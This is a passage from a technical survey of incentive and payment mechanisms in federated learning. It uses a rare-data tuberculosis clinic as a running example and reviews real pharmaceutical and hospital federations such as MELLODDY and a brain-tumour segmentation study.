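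The mechanism was tested on two clients. Client 1 collects x = (cos θ, sin θ), and client 2 collects (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angle θ determines how much client 1's data overlap with each of client 2's two kinds. The mechanism led to more data collection than ordinary sharing at every angle and cost ratio tested.

We can solve one of these cases by hand, with costs of 0.002 for client 1 and 0.003 for client 2. At θ = 45°, under ordinary sharing, client 1 supplies 250 records and client 2 supplies 250 of each of its two kinds, 750 in all. Under the mechanism, client 1 supplies about 1,180 and client 2 about 770 of each kind, roughly 2,700 in all. As with accuracy shaping, neither client ends up better off than if it had trained alone. At θ = 0, client 1's records are the same as one of client 2's kinds but cost less. Under ordinary sharing, client 1 then collects 500 of them, and client 2 collects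 none of that kind and only 333 of the other.

The threat of lower accuracy does not influence a client that needs nothing from the others. If clients' data lie in entirely separate directions and each client cares only about its own data, each collects the same 1/c records with or without the group, and no mechanism of this type can get it to collect more. Clients B and C in the earlier regression were in this position. A complementary client responds to the threat only if it also wants to predict well on data like the others'.

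The theory also assumes that clients and server know which inputs each client can collect, and Huang and colleagues leave the case of unknown inputs to future work. Checking what clients report could put unusual ones at a disadvantage. According to *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025), a common way to encourage honesty is to compare the mean of one participant's data with the mean of everyone else's. Under this comparison, an honest tuberculosis clinic could appear to be lying if the other participants are general hospitals. The mechanism in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) rewards larger submissions, but it assumes that all participants draw their data from the same distribution.

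### Complementary data can also lead to waste

In the log illustration, each client could collect only one kind of data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) considers clients that also find the other's kind, but only rarely. Each client wants to keep the model's error on its own distribution below a threshold with high probability, at the lowest possible cost to itself.

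In one example, Alice and Bob must both learn the labels of two cases, A and B. Suppose 98% of Alice's records show A and 2% show B, while Bob's proportions are the reverse. One record from each of them covers both cases with a probability of 96%. If Bob supplies nothing, Alice must label 149 records to be 95% sure of having a B. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the second, Alice cannot label fewer records without missing her 95% target, and Bob has no reason to start supplying any.

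Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other cases even the lowest-cost equilibrium can cost arbitrarily many times as much as the best joint plan. Some cases have no equilibrium in which clients choose fixed amounts. Finding the best plan is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a planner who could assign the work, but they give an algorithm that finds a plan whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the best.

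The planner must also learn each client's distribution, and clients might lie about theirs to get less work. Procaccia and colleagues propose reimbursing each client's labelling costs, plus or minus a fixed amount. A client then cares only about whether the model meets its target, and lying can only endanger that. For two clients, they show that under certain conditions this is the only payment rule that gives clients no reason to lie and depends on a client's report only through the assigned workload. The scheme may need outside money, which a group of hospitals might not have, although joining fees could recover part of it.

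### Payments that drive a client away

Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, let clients pay one another. Client i's accuracy is

1 − (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ)^(−β),

where sⱼ is the number of records from client j, wᵢⱼ is how relevant they are to client i, and β determines how quickly returns diminish. One payment scheme gives every client its Shapley value, calculated on the sum of all clients' accuracies. Clients then collect more data than is best for the group, because the Shapley value also rewards what their records would have added to smaller groups, where data are scarcer.

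When clients' data differ, Shapley payments can also leave a client worse off than training alone. Suppose β = 1 and a client has 9 records, which give it an accuracy of 0.9. A partner has 9 records that are just as relevant to this client, but the client's records are useless to the partner. Training on both sets of records raises the client's accuracy to 0.947. The client's records add 0.9 if they come first and 0.047 if they come second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.474. It would have to pay the partner the rest, which would leave it with about half of what it had alone.

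Alkarmi and colleagues compare this with the externality mechanism, an older scheme from the economics of public goods that charges each client according to the marginal benefit it receives from the others' data. The mechanism leads to the best total outcome for the group and, under mild technical conditions, leaves no client worse off than it would be alone. This result requires that nobody's data harm anyone and that each client's data benefit at least three clients, including the owner, so it does not cover a specialist whose data benefit only one other client. The mechanism also lacks the fairness of Shapley payments. In one example with three clients, one received 80% of its Shapley value and another 139%.

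The weights wᵢⱼ describe relevance, not complementarity. A record with a weight of 3 counts as three of the client's own records, however many similar records the group already has. A second tuberculosis clinic would therefore get the same weight as the first, even though its data would be less useful.

### Which coalitions hold together

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning*, treat each client's data as fixed and ask which clients would agree to work together. In their first example, all data come from one distribution and the clients' datasets are nested, so client 1's records are a subset of client 2's, and so on up to client N. Client N already has every record, gains nothing from the others and leaves. Client N − 1 now has the largest dataset, so it leaves too, and eventually every client trains alone. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated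 Learning* (2025) analyses the thresholds at which such "domino exits" occur. The example depends on exact nesting, because if each client had even a few records of its own, the largest client could still gain a little from the others.

Cui and colleagues find the groups that would hold together as follows.

1. For each client, they look for the smallest set of partners that gives it the best possible model.
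2. They draw an arrow to the client from each of these partners. The result is the benefit graph.
3. They find the graph's strongly connected components, the largest groups in which arrows lead from every member to every other member, directly or through others.
4. They keep the groups whose members need nobody outside. These are stable coalitions. They remove them and repeat the process with the remaining clients.

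Partners can help each other indirectly. In one example, client 1 helps client 3, client 3 helps client 2, and client 2 helps client 1. If client 1 left, client 3 would have no reason to stay, and then neither would client 2. A client that wants partners but helps no one ends up alone.

Testing every possible set of partners would take too long, so Cui and colleagues train a network that outputs a model for any weighting of the clients' losses. For each client, they search for the weighting that works best on its validation data, and the client needs the partners with weights above zero. All clients must take part in this trial before anyone knows who will work with whom, so the paper suggests that an impartial third party, such as an industry association, should run it.

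A test on synthetic data used six clients in two groups with opposite labels. When clients had few records and differed little within a group, each group formed a coalition. With ten times as many records and larger differences, every client preferred to train alone. This agrees with the earlier theory that clients with more data should be more selective about partners.

Another test used census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. One client held data on about 500 people with doctorates, the other on more than 30,000 people without. Cooperation raised the small client's accuracy from 66.9% to 77.0% but lowered the large client's from 83.5% to 82.8%, so in equilibrium they do not cooperate. The small client has data that the large one lacks, but this data doesn't help the large client, which is tested only on people without doctorates. The tuberculosis clinic would be in the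 same position if the general hospitals never expected to treat the disease. By contrast, when ten clients held two classes each of CIFAR-10, all ten formed one coalition and average accuracy rose from 86.46% to 92.47%. Although the clients had different classes, they could all use the same visual features.

Cui and colleagues then predicted deaths in intensive care at ten hospitals in the American eICU database. Five had about 1,000 patients each and five about 100. Hospitals 0 and 3 needed only each other. Hospital 9, one of the small ones, had nothing to offer and stayed alone, and the other seven formed a coalition. The AUCs, in per cent, for some of them were:

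| Hospital | Alone | Free choice of partners | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.89 | 76.35 | 77.93 |
| 3 | 68.83 | 70.52 | 70.64 |
| 2 | 61.83 | 80.28 | 70.47 |
| 5 (small) | 59.65 | 82.46 | 64.92 |
| 9 (small) | 70.00 | 83.33 | 70.00 |
| Average of all ten | 66.4 | 75.9 | 70.1 |

Because the hospitals acted in their own interest, they missed out on about 6 of the 9.5 points they could have gained on average. Small hospitals 5, 8 and 9 missed out on the most, between 13 and 18 points each. The figures for the small hospitals are very uncertain, because over 90% of the outcomes were negative and each score depends on a handful of deaths. The equilibrium also rules out side payments. Cui and colleagues mention that their results could be used as a basis for charging or paying clients, which might persuade hospitals 0 and 3 to let others in.

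### When the useful partner is a rival

These models assume that clients don't object to one another's improvement. Two hospitals in the same city may object strongly, yet each may hold the data that the other needs most. *FedCompetitors* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a second graph that records which clients compete. It then applies the principle that "the friend of my enemy is my enemy", so a client may not help a rival either directly or through a chain of other clients.

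Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 are rivals and both could benefit from the tuberculosis clinic's images. The clinic may help both as long as it learns from neither. If it learns from hospital 1, it can no longer help hospital 2, because hospital 1's knowledge might reach hospital 2 through the clinic. The algorithm considers the clients one at a time, starting with those whose data could benefit the others most, and gives each its best partners among those the rule still allows.

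With ten clients on CIFAR-10 and a 20% chance that any two compete, the method reached 91.33% accuracy, compared with 86.46% for training alone. That is only about a point below the 92.47% that Cui and colleagues got with a similar set-up and no competition. Each client was tested only on its own two classes, so no client needed a class that only a rival held, and other clients could easily replace a rival. In a test on ten eICU hospitals, with rivalries invented by Tan and colleagues, the average AUC rose from 63.5% for training alone to 82.3%. But the third hospital, one of the two with two rivals, scored 69.18%, hardly more than its 68.94% alone.

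Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, prevent free-riding by adding the rule that a client may benefit from others if and only if it benefits someone else. Their method, FedEgoists, divides the clients into separate coalitions that contain no rivals. It starts from groups of clients that don't compete, finds the strongly connected components in each, and merges coalitions when this helps someone and breaks neither rule. The clinic would now have to choose between hospitals 1 and 2, since it can no longer help both without getting anything in return. The worst-case running time grows as 3^(n/3), which is manageable for ten clients but comes to about 10¹⁶ steps for a hundred.

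FedEgoists gained little over training alone on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client. It scored 81.35% when 5% of pairs competed and 82.54% when 40% did, compared with 80.47% alone. More competition leaves fewer possible partners, so accuracy should have fallen if partners mattered much. On a Dirichlet split of CIFAR-100, FedEgoists was 2.7 points worse than training alone at the lowest level of competition and 3.8 points better at the highest. The gain was larger on the eICU hospitals, where the average AUC was 74.8%, compared with 58.0% alone and 72.6% for the next-best method. However, one hospital's score had a standard deviation of 33 points.

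Both methods avoid conflict by keeping rivals apart, so a client whose only complementary partner is a rival gets no help from it. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, instead look for a contract that rivals would sign. They model a firm's profit as its market share times its precision, the chance that a visitor accepts its offer. Firms with better models attract more visitors.

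Suppose a firm with n records has a precision of n/(n + 100), and market share is proportional to precision. A firm with 300 records has a precision of 0.75 and a rival with 100 has 0.50, so they split the market 60 to 40. If they pooled all their records, both would reach 0.80 and split the market equally. The large firm's profit would fall from 0.45 to 0.40, so it would refuse. Under the proposed contract, the large firm gets all 100 of its rival's records, and the rival gets about 14 of the large firm's. Their precision rises to 0.80 and 0.533, their market shares stay the same, and both firms' profits grow by 6.7%.

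Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that no other contract would make one firm better off without hurting another. If precision has diminishing returns, firms also gain nothing by understating how much data they have. In simulations using Expedia hotel bookings, profits rose by 8% to 68%, and rose most when the task was hard and the firms were similar in size.

The contract assumes that all records come from the same distribution, so only their number counts. If the small firm's 100 records covered customers that the large firm had never seen, they would improve the large firm's model by more than the formula predicts. The large firm would then take market share from the small firm. Colin-Mourre and colleagues describe accounting for differences in what the data contain as a natural next step.

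## Simulated reward schemes: what a complementary client would be paid

A contract that pays only by the number of records does not account for the value of the tuberculosis clinic's data. Researchers have simulated many other reward schemes, but under most of them a client with rare but useful data would receive little, and under some it would receive nothing.

### Paying for volume

The simplest scheme pays a fixed price per record. The clinic, with 500 X-rays, would earn a twentieth of what each general hospital earns for its 10,000. A fixed price also encourages clients to gather large amounts of poor or fake data, as Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) point out in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*.

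Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, tested an alternative. Client n chooses qₙ, the probability that it trains in a given round, and the server pays it Pₙqₙ. Training costs the client cₙqₙ², so a client with no interest of its own in the model chooses qₙ = Pₙ/(2cₙ). The server divides each update by qₙ, so clients that train rarely count for more when they do. The convergence bound then contains the term

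Σ (1 − qₙ)aₙ²Gₙ²/qₙ,

where aₙ is the client's share of all records and Gₙ limits the size of its gradients. This term measures what training loses when clients stay away.

Minimising it on a fixed budget gives a price that rises with aₙGₙ. For clients with equal costs and no interest of their own, total pay is proportional to (aₙGₙ)^(4/3). If the clinic's gradients were three times as large as a general hospital's, it would earn 8% as much as the hospital. If the price were proportional to dataset size, it would earn 0.25% as much, because the lower price would also make it train less often.

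Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 40 small computers, giving each pricing scheme the same budget. With their prices, training reached the target accuracy in 668, 411 and 1,412 seconds in three tests. It took 759, 1,096 and 1,766 seconds with prices proportional to dataset size, and 871, 1,767 and 2,645 seconds with a uniform price.

Gradient size is only a rough sign of useful data. A client with rare cases has large gradients while the shared model gets those cases wrong, but so does a client with wrong labels. The term for each client also doesn't depend on what data the others hold, so two clinics with the same kind of patients would get the same price.

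A client that values the shared model for its own use gets a lower price, and above a certain level of interest in the model it has to pay the server. In one test with 40 clients, the number that paid rose from zero to five as average interest rose from 0 to 80,000. A tuberculosis clinic that badly needed the hospitals' model could therefore have to pay to supply data that only it has. The scheme assumes that the server knows each client's costs and interest.

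### Unusual data lower the pay

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, base pay on how unusual a client's data are, and unusual data lower it. Their measure, δₖ, is half the earth mover's distance from the client's class mix to a reference mix that the server announces, not to the mix of the other clients. It is 0 for identical mixes and close to 1 for a client that holds only a very rare class. The server compares client k with a randomly chosen peer j, and client k's pay rises with

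Q / (Φδₖ² + Φδⱼ² + Υ),

where the server sets Q, and Φ and Υ depend on the training settings.

The random peer is meant to keep clients honest. The server cannot inspect their data, but it can compare the losses of two clients' models on a validation set that follows the reference mix. Clients cannot easily collude if they do not know their peer. However, the payment formula uses an upper bound on the difference in losses, not the measured difference. The bound contains both distances, so the server still needs to know or estimate each client's class mix. A small measured difference could also mean that both models are equally poor.

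Suppose the reference matches the general hospitals' patients, so the hospitals' distance is about 0 and the clinic's is about 1. Suppose also that Φ = 300 and Υ = 200, the low ends of the ranges that Pang and colleagues estimate, and that pay is proportional to the ratio, although their experiments use a logarithm. The clinic would then earn half as much as a general hospital, far more than it would at a price per record, because the formula does not depend on the number of records. But a hospital whose random peer was the clinic would earn only 40% of what it would earn if its peer were another hospital, which gives the hospitals a reason to keep the clinic out.

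The scheme also pays clients to make their data more ordinary. To bring its distance down to about 0.1, the clinic would have to add 4,500 X-rays without tuberculosis, which the hospitals already have plenty of. If the reference were half tuberculosis cases and half other cases, the clinic and the hospitals would all have a distance of about 0.5 and earn the same.

Both schemes derive prices from convergence bounds, but they treat an unusual client in opposite ways. Luo and colleagues aim for a model that fits everyone's data and calculate how much a client's absence would hurt it. Pang and colleagues calculate how much faster training would be if the client's data were closer to the reference. In their experiments, greater skew lowered accuracy and clients' utilities stayed roughly stable during training, but they did not test what the model would lose without an unusual client.

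### Better models as payment

Paying clients in money requires a budget and an agreed price for each contribution. Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, pay them with better models during training instead, so that clients need not wait until the end for their reward. In each round, a client receives the average of its own update and those of a random selection of other clients. The share of the other clients that it draws on is

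γ = (p/p_max)^(1−κ), up to a maximum of 1,

where p is the client's contribution, p_max is a ceiling set in advance and κ controls how equally the server shares. The method works with any measure of contribution, so the clinic's reward depends on the measure the group chooses.

If the three hospitals and the clinic measured contribution in records, with a ceiling of 10,000 and κ = 0, the clinic's γ would be 0.05. The server rounds up, so the clinic would receive one hospital's update per round, while each hospital would receive everyone's. Because the method gives equal weight to every update it includes, the clinic's update would make up a quarter of each hospital's average, compared with 1.6% under FedAvg.

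Random selection also affects which clients learn the rare classes. In a group of 50, a client entitled to half of the other updates would receive any particular client's update in only about half of the rounds. This matters little for a class that many clients hold, but if only one other client holds a class, the updates received in the remaining rounds would not cover it.

Wu and colleagues simulated 50 clients in 29 combinations of dataset and split. In 24 of them, their method had the highest or joint-highest share of clients whose model was at least as accurate as one trained alone. On CIFAR-10 with three classes per client, this share was 46%, compared with at most 2% for the other methods. More than half of these clients still got a less accurate model than they had trained alone, although in theory no client should lose. The proof assumes that rewards never fall as contributions grow,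 which does not always hold for test accuracy.

Like Xu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues measure success by how closely clients' final accuracy tracks the accuracy they reach alone, which counts against specialists. Their scheme can treat low contributors harshly. On CIFAR-100 with unequal amounts of data, a client they call a free-rider reached only 4.6% accuracy with κ = 0, and 19.2% with κ = 0.8. If the group measured contributions by number of records, it would treat the tuberculosis clinic in much the same way.

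The method softens this by giving each client a small chance q of receiving a common reference model in every round. Wu and colleagues prove that all clients eventually reach the best model this way, so larger contributors benefit mainly by reaching it sooner. In one test, raising q from 0 to 0.01 lowered the correlation between reward and contribution from 0.88 to 0.61.

*Aequa* (Tastan et al., 2025) trains one network that still works when parts of it are removed, and gives each client a wider or narrower version according to its contribution. *Adaptive Dual-Mode Distillation with Incentive Schemes for Scalable, Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Iqbal, 2025) passes the global model's knowledge to every participant regardless of contribution, so the clinic would receive as much as a free-rider. These rewards, like the threat of a weaker model, would not influence a clinic whose own model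 already serves its patients well.

### iPFL, a market for similar models

*Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets* combines money and models. In its market, iPFL, clients buy and sell trained models through a neutral server. A client can do both, only buy or only sell. The trades form a graph in which aᵢⱼ = 1 if client i buys client j's model. In each round, a client's utility is its gain from the models it buys, minus a cost cᵢ for every client that buys its model, minus its net payments. The gain is

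Gᵢ = √(Kᵢ/Nᵢ) − √(Kᵢ/(Nᵢ + M)),

where Nᵢ is the client's number of records, M is the number of records behind the models it buys, and Kᵢ describes how much it wants more data. The formula has diminishing returns but ignores what the records contain.

The server tries to minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ(Nⱼ/Nᵢ) d(θᵢ, θⱼ) − (total utility of all clients).

The first term is the clients' losses on their own data. The second penalizes every trade between models that are far apart, where d is the distance between them. Each round has four steps.

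1. Clients train their models, staying close to the models they bought in the previous round, and send the results to the server.
2. For each buyer, the server adds sellers one at a time. It includes seller j only if the extra gain exceeds cⱼ plus the distance charge λ(Nⱼ/Nᵢ)d(θᵢ, θⱼ).
3. The buyer owes each seller the gain it would lose without that seller, minus the distance charge.
4. The buyer pays and receives a mixture that pulls its own model towards the sellers' models. It can also leave and keep its best model so far.

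These rules make the market individually rational. The price is the extra gain minus the distance charge, and a sale takes place only if the price exceeds the seller's cost, so sellers always cover their costs. Buyers never pay more than they gain, because returns diminish and the extra gains from individual sellers add up to no more than the total gain.

Truthfulness here refers more narrowly to the seller's reported cost, which decides whether a sale takes place but does not affect the price. Overstating the cost can therefore only lose sales. In one test, a client had a utility of 617 when it reported its true cost and zero when it reported twice that cost.

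The protection against exaggerated dataset sizes is weaker. The paper proves that nobody buys from a client whose claimed size grows without limit, and in the test a client that claimed ten times its true size earned nothing. But smaller exaggerations can be profitable. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 records and K = 10,000 buys from two hospitals of the same size, and λd is 0.05 for both. Each seller earns 0.080. If one of them claimed 15,000 records, its price would rise to 0.098. A client that also buys models might lose by this lie, because the server would treat it as needing less data, but a pure seller would not.

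### When iPFL would pass over the clinic

Suppose the same hospital could also buy the clinic's model. The paper does not test this case, but its formulas imply that the clinic would add 0.0048 to the buyer's gain, about 4% of what each of the other hospitals adds, because the gain counts only the clinic's 500 records. They also imply that, after the distance charge, the clinic could sell its model only if its λd were below 0.095. The other hospitals' λd is 0.05, so the clinic could not sell its model if it were twice as far from the buyer's as theirs are. As with FedSaC's similarity measure, label skew alone could make the distance that large.

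A fixed cost of sharing also hurts small sellers most. If each seller's cost were 0.005, the clinic could not sell its model even with no distance charge, while the hospitals still could. The price the clinic could charge falls as the buyer adds ordinary data. The clinic would add 0.024 to the gain of a hospital with no other partners, but only a fifth as much once that hospital had bought from two other sellers, even though neither supplies the tuberculosis cases the hospital lacks.

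The distance charge protects buyers from sabotage. In a simulated market with 12 clients, one client sold random models and the others isolated it. In this market, a complementary seller looks similar to that client, because there is no test of whether a distant model improves the buyer's predictions.

The language-model experiments also favoured similar partners. In the mixed test, three clients held financial news for sentiment analysis and five held programming exercises. The results were:

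| Method | Finance, accuracy (%) | Code, tasks passed (%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 50.61 | 13.54 | 0 |
| FedAvg | 49.94 | 15.00 | 58.2 |
| CFL | 52.28 | 14.15 | 58.2 |
| pFedGraph | 50.00 | 14.27 | 137.7 |
| iPFL | 53.11 | 15.85 | 208.1 |

iPFL's average utility was 51% higher than that of pFedGraph, the best baseline. But iPFL directly optimises this utility, which counts records and costs, and the baselines do not. The gains in model quality were about 0.8 points over the best baseline on each task, no more than the variation between results. Within each group, the clients drew on the same dataset, so the obvious partners were similar ones. Nobody held finance or programming data that the rest of its group lacked and needed.

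### Bargaining by a sole holder

In the class-coverage example, only C holds classes 9 and 10, while A and B each hold the other eight. C's bargaining power is limited because the group would lose only 0.2 without C.

Suppose instead that the model is worthless unless it covers all ten classes, because a regulator won't approve it otherwise. C needs only one of A and B, so they can undercut each other until C takes almost everything. Shapley payments would limit C's share to 0.67 and give A and B 0.17 each, but only if C agrees to them before it knows how badly the others need it.

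Some schemes reward early joiners more, which could discourage a sole holder from waiting for a better offer. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) makes an exception for necessary parties, without which the group's data are worth nothing, and gives them equal rewards regardless of when they join. If B left, A and C would both be necessary and get half each, although A holds eight classes and C two. The rule protects a specialist whom the group finds late, but it would also give C no reason to join early.

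Replaceable clients have the opposite problem. If A and B are interchangeable, a market can buy data from only one of them and get the same model either way, but the other earns nothing. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues observe more generally that different choices of data can bring a data market the same revenue but pay the sellers very different amounts.

### Newcomers and duplicates

If client D joins with classes 9 and 10, C's Shapley value falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and its leave-one-out score falls to zero. C therefore has a reason to keep out another client with the same classes, even one whose extra cases would improve the model. A can also gain at B's expense by registering twice.

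Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that Shapley values reward such copying when returns diminish. One alternative they study is the Banzhaf value, which averages a client's marginal contribution over all groups of the other clients, with equal weight on each group. When A registers twice, each copy adds value only to groups that contain neither the other copy nor B. These are a quarter of the groups, so each copy gets 0.2 and A's total stays at 0.4. A third registration would lower the total to 0.3.

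The Banzhaf value has two drawbacks as a payment rule. A's copying lowers B's score from 0.4 to 0.2, although B has done nothing wrong. The scores also add up to only 0.8 after the copying, and scaling them up to pay out the full amount would give A 0.5, so copying would be profitable again.

Ohrimenko and colleagues instead require every client that supplies data to submit a task on which it wants a better model, and to pay for its own improvement. The payments go into a common fund, which the market divides among the clients by Shapley value. The value of a group is the accuracy of its joint model plus the improvements of all its members. With A, B and C, the improvements are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, so the fund is 1.2. C pays the most because it learns eight new classes while the others learn two. It also receives the largest share, 0.51, so on balance it pays 0.29 for an improvement worth 0.8,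 while A and B earn 0.15 each. If C needed only its own two classes, it would have no improvement and would pay nothing into the fund.

The table compares the three methods. For the market, it shows what a client earns or pays on balance.

| Case | Shapley, A | Shapley, C | Banzhaf, A | Banzhaf, C | Market, A | Market, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.15 | −0.29 |
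| A registers twice | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.11 | −0.16 |
| D joins with C's classes | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.33 | −0.33 |

In the market with fees, copying lowers A's earnings because each copy must pay for its own improvement. C also loses much less when a newcomer joins. When D joins, C's income from the fund falls only from 0.51 to 0.47, because D also pays into the fund.

Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that their scheme protects against copying if each client's data become more valuable as others join, the opposite of diminishing returns. The class-coverage example doesn't meet this condition, but the fee still protects against copying in that case.

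### Faked rarity and the test set

Schemes that penalise distance would make it less profitable to fake a rare class with false labels, but they would also penalise a real specialist. A better defence is to check whether the data improve predictions on real cases of the class. If the test set contains such cases, false labels earn nothing for that class and may reduce accuracy on the others.

Simulations in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) support this approach for altered data in general. One data source tried several kinds of untruthful submission while the others submitted their real data. The source got its highest Shapley value by submitting its real data on all but one dataset. The result is weaker evidence for cases where several clients lie at once.

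In the market of Ohrimenko and colleagues, each client supplies its own validation data, which describe the model it wants to buy. To stop clients from submitting a misleading task to get a useful model cheaply, the market trains each model to do well only on the requested task. A hospital that wants to detect tuberculosis must therefore submit tuberculosis images. Rare cases count in the valuation only if a buyer has some to submit.

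The hospitals that need the clinic most have the fewest tuberculosis cases for testing its contribution. With only 10 tuberculosis images, they would estimate the share of cases the model detects with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, compared with up to 5 points with 100 images. At one case in 3,000 patients, they would have to examine about 300,000 X-rays to find 100 cases. The extra test images would probably have to come from a second tuberculosis clinic, which could then offer to join in place of the first.

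## Observations from real collaborations between hospitals and companies

Hospitals and drug companies have been training models together on their own records for several years. None of their federations was designed to compare a similar partner with a complementary one, but some have published enough to show what data each member held and which members gained. It is harder to tell whether a gain came from more data or from different data. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline, since a federated model can be far better than a public one but only slightly better than one a member could train alone.

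### MELLODDY: ten drug companies

MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022, trained models to predict how molecules will behave in laboratory tests, called assays. Its ten members included AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK. Together they held more than 2.6 billion measurements on 21 million molecules from 40,000 assays (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023, *MELLODDY*).

Two companies' assays can give different results for the same molecule, which would be concept shift if all ten companies trained one complete model. hdpharm's *Paper comment* (2023), a chemist's review of the project, explains that the companies avoided this by sharing only a "trunk", the layers that turn a molecule's structure into a list of features. Each company kept to itself the final layers that predict its own assays. The platform combined the companies' gradients after every small batch, so there were no extra local steps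 to cause client drift. But a company could learn from the others' results only through the trunk, even if a rival had run practically the same assay.

All ten companies improved on the models they had trained alone, but the gains were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, reports average gains of 4% for classification and 2% for regression. These percentages are the share of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect score that the federated model closed. The companies' own classifiers had areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, so a 4% gain would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71.

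Gains were markedly larger for pharmacokinetics, which concerns how the body absorbs and removes a drug, and for safety panels, which test for unwanted effects. This is probably because drug companies run these tests in similar ways whatever diseases they work on, but on different molecules. If so, the companies are complementary clients in the strict sense. But if each company also had few such measurements, more data of any sort might have helped just as much.

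The project also used conformal prediction to estimate the range of molecules the models could handle. This technique gives each molecule a set of possible labels that contains the true label at a fixed rate, such as 95% of the time. A confident prediction has one label, "active" or "inactive", and an uncertain one may have both. Conformal efficiency is the share of molecules that get a single label. A company can calculate it for untested molecules, so *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* proposes it as a stand-in for the range. In interim assessments, the median increase in conformal efficiency over the companies' own models was 5.5%, and the review gives a median of 12%.

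One would expect a wider range from partners with different molecules. But the 95% rate holds only if new molecules resemble those used to set the thresholds, which hdpharm describes as hard to achieve in a federation. Most of the newly covered molecules were predicted to be inactive, and efficiency can rise simply because a model has become more accurate on familiar molecules.

Heyndrickx and colleagues found that more data kept improving the models, with diminishing returns. Nobody knows how much of that data was repetition, because companies keep even the similarity between their molecules and a rival's secret. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the project therefore could not compute a full table of similarities across companies.

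### Networks that train on private structures and assays

In the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, run by the Berlin firm Apheris, drug companies improve models that predict the shape of a protein together with a molecule bound to it. Such models learn mostly from a public archive of about 240,000 structures. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have many more such structures and keep them private. John Karanicolas of AbbVie told Nature that the companies hold exactly the data the archive is missing, as reported in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*.

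Five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) trained the open model OpenFold3 further on 20,167 private structures. Apheris' *Insights into the unknown* reports the results on 1,056 other private structures. The share of predictions with an accurate interface between protein and drug rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share with the drug in the correct position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The strongest public model scored ten or eleven percentage points lower than the five companies' model on each measure.

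The companies' data were therefore complementary to the public archive, but they may not have been complementary to one another. Apheris reports that the federated model also beat every model trained further on a single company's data, but its headline figures don't include the margin. The companies supplied about 4,000 structures each on average, so the federated model had about five times as much private data as a single-company model. Training one model on 4,000 structures from one company, and another on 4,000 drawn equally from all five, would separate the effect of variety from that of volume. The test structures came from the same five companies, so the results don't show how well the model would perform on a sixth company's structures.

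Before training, the companies agreed on a common data format and quality thresholds, which probably removed some differences that would have harmed the model. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that each company used 16 GPUs and sent an update every ten training steps, and that the server waited for all five updates so that the companies would contribute equally.

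A follow-up called AISB Bind will predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins. Its members are AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson. Apheris describes their data as complementary because they include structures, precise binding measurements and results from mass screening. Here "complementary" refers to the kinds of measurement, not to one company covering molecules that the others lack. AISB Bind has no results yet. Apheris also runs a network on drug absorption and toxicity, with over a million measurements from 710 assays, according to its *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*.

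The FAITE Consortium (2025), whose members are AbbVie, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and UCB, is trying the same approach with biological drugs such as antibodies. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Marti Head of Amgen said that such data often come from varied assays and conditions, which limits how well models work across companies. These differences may be closer to concept shift than to complementarity. FAITE was still running a pilot in April 2026.

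### Brain tumours at 71 sites

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour with about three cases per 100,000 people, on MRI scans. The study covered 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The researchers trained a starting model on a public dataset of 231 cases from 16 of the sites. Another 49 sites joined the federation, so 65 contributed to training, and the remaining six supplied only test cases.

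The researchers scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the model's and the expert's outlines, divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The table shows the starting model's score at the member sites and how much the final model improved on it. The member sites had set aside a fifth of their cases for this test.

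| Region | Starting score, members | Gain, members | Gain, six left-out sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core (relevant to surgery) | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
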